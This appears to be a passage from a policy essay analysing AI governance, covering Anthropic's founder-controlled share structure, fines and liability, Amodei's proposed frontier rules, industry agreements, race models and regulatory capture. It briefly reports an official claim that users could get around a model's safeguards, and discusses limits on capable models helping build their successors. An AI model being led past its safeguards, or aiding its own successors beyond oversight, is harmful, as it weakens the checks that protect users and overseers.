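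The founders' control will become more concentrated as they leave. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Directing 50.1% of the general votes takes four founders while all seven remain, but only two when three remain. If each founder had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the share would last about eleven years on average.

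Once that share disappears, so does class E, and presumably the power of founders and staff to overrule the trust. Public investors would then control the general votes, but the trust would still choose most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the directors would also be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes it harder to take over the board quickly.

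### What a charter can and can't resist

This structure protects Anthropic's leaders from impatient shareholders. Investors can sell, but they can't vote in a chief executive who promises faster releases. They may not mind this much. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that American technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But strong companies can more easily insist on such terms, so the terms may not have caused the difference.

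But customers can still leave, suppliers still expect payment for computing power, and staff can still resign. These pressures always mattered more than shareholders' votes. The founders also have reasons to want growth. Each holds about 240 million class A shares, worth roughly $29 billion at the closing price on 3 December. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still keep nearly $6 billion, and a higher share price also means more money for charity.

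The charter allows caution but doesn't require it. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may judge risks well, but they depend on other people to tell them what the models can do.

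Founders can also rewrite a charter. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that the first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no founder share and left control with the trust. Anthropic added the share in a later draft. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the terms they agreed to in 2025.

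Even a charter that worked perfectly would leave the selection effect in place. Selection depends on traits that last, and the charter would make a company's caution last longer. If careful developers grow more slowly, a developer that can't abandon its caution will keep losing influence. A charter is therefore most useful to a company that is already strong, because it lets that company give up some of its advantage for safety.

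### How a rule for everyone changes the sums

In the earlier example of the $2 billion accident, a developer gained $10 million by releasing early, and its own share of the expected harm was only $5 million. Suppose $8 million of that gain came from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. If the law makes every developer finish its tests, the rival can't take those customers while the developer waits. Releasing early would then gain the developer only $2 million, less than its share of the expected harm, so waiting is more profitable.

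Liability makes the developer pay for more of the harm. The developer in the example had only $500 million to cover $2 billion of damage. If the law also required it to carry $1 billion of insurance, it would bear three-quarters of the expected cost of the harm, or $15 million, as long as the insurer charged a hasty developer the full cost of its risk. But a court acts only after an accident and must establish who caused it. A testing rule can work before anyone is hurt, though it depends on regulators choosing the right tests.

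The laws now in force rely mostly on disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic supported as transparency legislation. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the example, even if a fine of that size were certain, it would raise the cost of haste only from $5 million to $6 million.

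The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion, based on its revenue of $35 billion over the year to September. A 10% chance of that fine would mean an expected loss of about $100 million, compared with the $10 million gain from early release.

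Congress has passed nothing comparable. Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that federal legislation has largely stalled, but this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. They may still meet resistance from the White House.

### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

Amodei wants Congress to go beyond disclosure. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed account of his proposals, which would apply only to frontier developers:

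- They would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a dangerous one.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model couldn't help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
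- Regulators could stop a developer from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability if its safety measures hadn't kept up.

The waiting period most directly affects who stays ahead. Suppose a developer needs four months to build each new model, and each model multiplies its lead by 1.5, as in the strongest version of the feedback loop described earlier. A developer that starts with 60% of users would have 80% after a year. A three-month wait after each model would cut the number of cycles in a year from 3 to about 1.7, and the developer would reach only 69%. In practice, the wait would probably slow the leader less than this, because research could continue with older models.

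Buyers can't see how carefully a developer tests, and evaluators with good access would help with this. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Risk reports are also easy to game. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping another as its real policy.

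A power to block models can shift business between developers if officials use it unevenly. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials said they had learned from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also makes its own models, that users could get around Fable's safeguards. In *AI #173*, thezvi argued that the supposed workaround amounted to asking Fable to fix insecure code, and that an older Claude model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily found the same weaknesses. If so, the order cost Anthropic sales without denying attackers much. Days before the order, Amodei had proposed safeguards against political favouritism.

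Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. An effective ban would remove the reward for building such AI first. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable.

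### Agreements between developers

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. They wanted the whole industry to agree on common safety guidelines, because otherwise a more careful company would lose out to its competitors. They didn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the guidelines.

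They also proposed measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which makes their results hard to compare. This is a serious weakness in the proposal because an agreement lasts only if the parties can tell when someone breaks it.

Suppose each developer earns 10 a quarter while an agreement holds and 6 a quarter after it collapses, and a developer that cheats earns 16 a quarter until the others find out. If they find out after one quarter, the cheat has gained 6 and loses more than that over the next two quarters. If they take a year, it has gained 24 and takes six quarters after the collapse to lose that much. By then it might have a lead that nobody can close. Tech Trenches complains that no outsider can see when Anthropic starts a training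 run, and Anthropic's rivals cannot see it either.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but is voluntary. In *AI #188*, thezvi reports that the signatories called it "morally binding" and that it gave developers the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards.

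Government approval matters because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If developers agreed to delay their models for safety reasons, a court might treat this as a conspiracy to limit supply. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it believed price competition would lead to dangerous work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that he wants the government to grant an antitrust exemption. Encouragement from the White House would protect developers less than an exemption, because state attorneys general and private companies can also bring antitrust cases.

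Developers are much freer to lobby together for a law. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court confirmed that joint lobbying doesn't break antitrust law even if the companies hope to eliminate competition. Competitors who can't safely agree to slow down can therefore campaign for a law requiring all of them to slow down.

### What race models suggest

The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows why a developer might want everyone bound to precautions before it binds itself. In the earlier case of two bitter rivals with a lead of 0.3 between them, the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader commits to full precautions and the runner-up doesn't, the runner-up can win with a safety level just below 0.7. The chance of disaster falls to about 30%, but the winner is now the less capable and less careful team. If both commit, the leader wins and there is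 no disaster.

In Polborn's basic model, by contrast, a commitment by only one developer makes nobody safer. The two models differ on what such a commitment achieves, but the results of both support a common rule.

The two models also differ on consolidation. In the first, having fewer teams makes the race safer when teams know nothing about capabilities, whereas in Polborn's example, going from three players to two makes it slightly more dangerous. Merging everyone into one developer ends the race in both models, but it also ends selection between companies. Whoever wins the struggle for control inside that developer then decides for everybody, and customers who dislike the result have no other developer to switch to.

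A publicly owned developer wouldn't need sales or investors, so it wouldn't shrink for being careful. But adding one might achieve little. In Polborn's example, a careful public developer that joined two private ones would lower the risk only from 9.1% to 8.7%, because the developer keenest to win still sets the level. Replacing both private developers with public ones that valued winning less than half as much would lower the risk to 4.3%. But governments may be keener to win than companies are, especially if they see the race as a contest with another state.

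### Rules that help the companies that ask for them

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a safety rule adds $0.50 per customer to a leading company's costs and $2 to those of its smaller rivals, which have fewer customers to spread the expense across. If the rivals raise their prices by $2, the leader can do the same and earn an extra $1.50 on each customer it keeps. A testing programme that cost $50 million a year would equal 0.14% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue but 10% of the revenue of a company with $500 million.

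This happened after the European Union began enforcing its data protection law in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week, websites were using 15% fewer technology suppliers for their European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention.

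If AI rules had a similar effect, they would favor decision-makers who are good at shaping and complying with regulation, which isn't the same as being careful. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, giving critics new evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill. One of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it.

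Amodei's exemption for smaller companies deals with part of the problem, since a start-up that builds on other companies' models wouldn't have to pay for the tests. But it doesn't help a company trying to become a frontier developer. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that when rules are aimed at developers that can afford large legal teams, those developers get to write the rules and shut out newcomers (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). He also complained that Amodei says little about how to keep the regulator honest.

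A company may still sincerely want rules because they relieve the pressure on it too. In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling described ice hockey players who went without helmets because their opponents did, although many would have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. An AI executive is in the same position if they think the whole industry is moving too fast but that slowing down alone would only reduce their company's influence. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation of regulatory capture for a different reason. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry.

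Both motives can be present at once, and we can't tell them apart by what an executive says. The positions a company takes on rules that would hurt it are better evidence. Amodei has asked for regulators who could block Anthropic's own models. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even when they comply with the rules. Those positions are hard to explain as capture alone, while the leaked bill, with its limits on state law, is easier to explain that way. Whatever the motive, lawmakers could reduce the danger by having the government pay for tests at companies new to the frontier, and by letting people with no stake in the leading developers set the standards.

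### Developers beyond the reach of the rules

A rule about selling models can cover foreign companies, because a government can keep a product off its own market. The European Union's law works this way. A rule about training or internal use is much harder to enforce abroad. Neither kind of rule lets a government recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If his waiting period set American developers back 90 days with each new model, and Chinese developers lost no time, a nine-month lead would be gone after three models. If the setback were 60 days, the lead would last for four models. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American developers would keep working during the wait, and Chinese developers, who learn partly from American models, would get those models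 later.

He therefore wants the rules to come with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. These controls might preserve the lead by slowing China, but would also give it less reason to accept limits of its own. The two governments have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't restrict what either country's developers may build.
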